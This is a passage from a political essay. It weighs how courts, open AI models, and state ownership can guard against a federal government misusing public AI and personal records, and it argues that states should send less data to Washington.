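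Courts add some protection, but they work best before the data has been moved. Open models also help, because if a president corrupted a public model, a state or university could keep running an earlier copy. That would protect access to reliable information, but it wouldn't help someone whose address ICE already has. An authoritarian government could also use the same open model to read intercepted messages.

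These replies therefore work well for some parts of the programme and badly for others. A bad government can misuse shares and computing centres, but a later one can take them back, especially if states and cities own many of them. Personal data is different because a later government can't undo the copying. Technoprogressives can defend public AI and a public share in AI companies if they divide control, but they should be much more reluctant to let Washington collect or combine records. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and could pass such limits, but Trump could veto them. For now, the states are better placed to act, by keeping the records they have and sending less to Washington.
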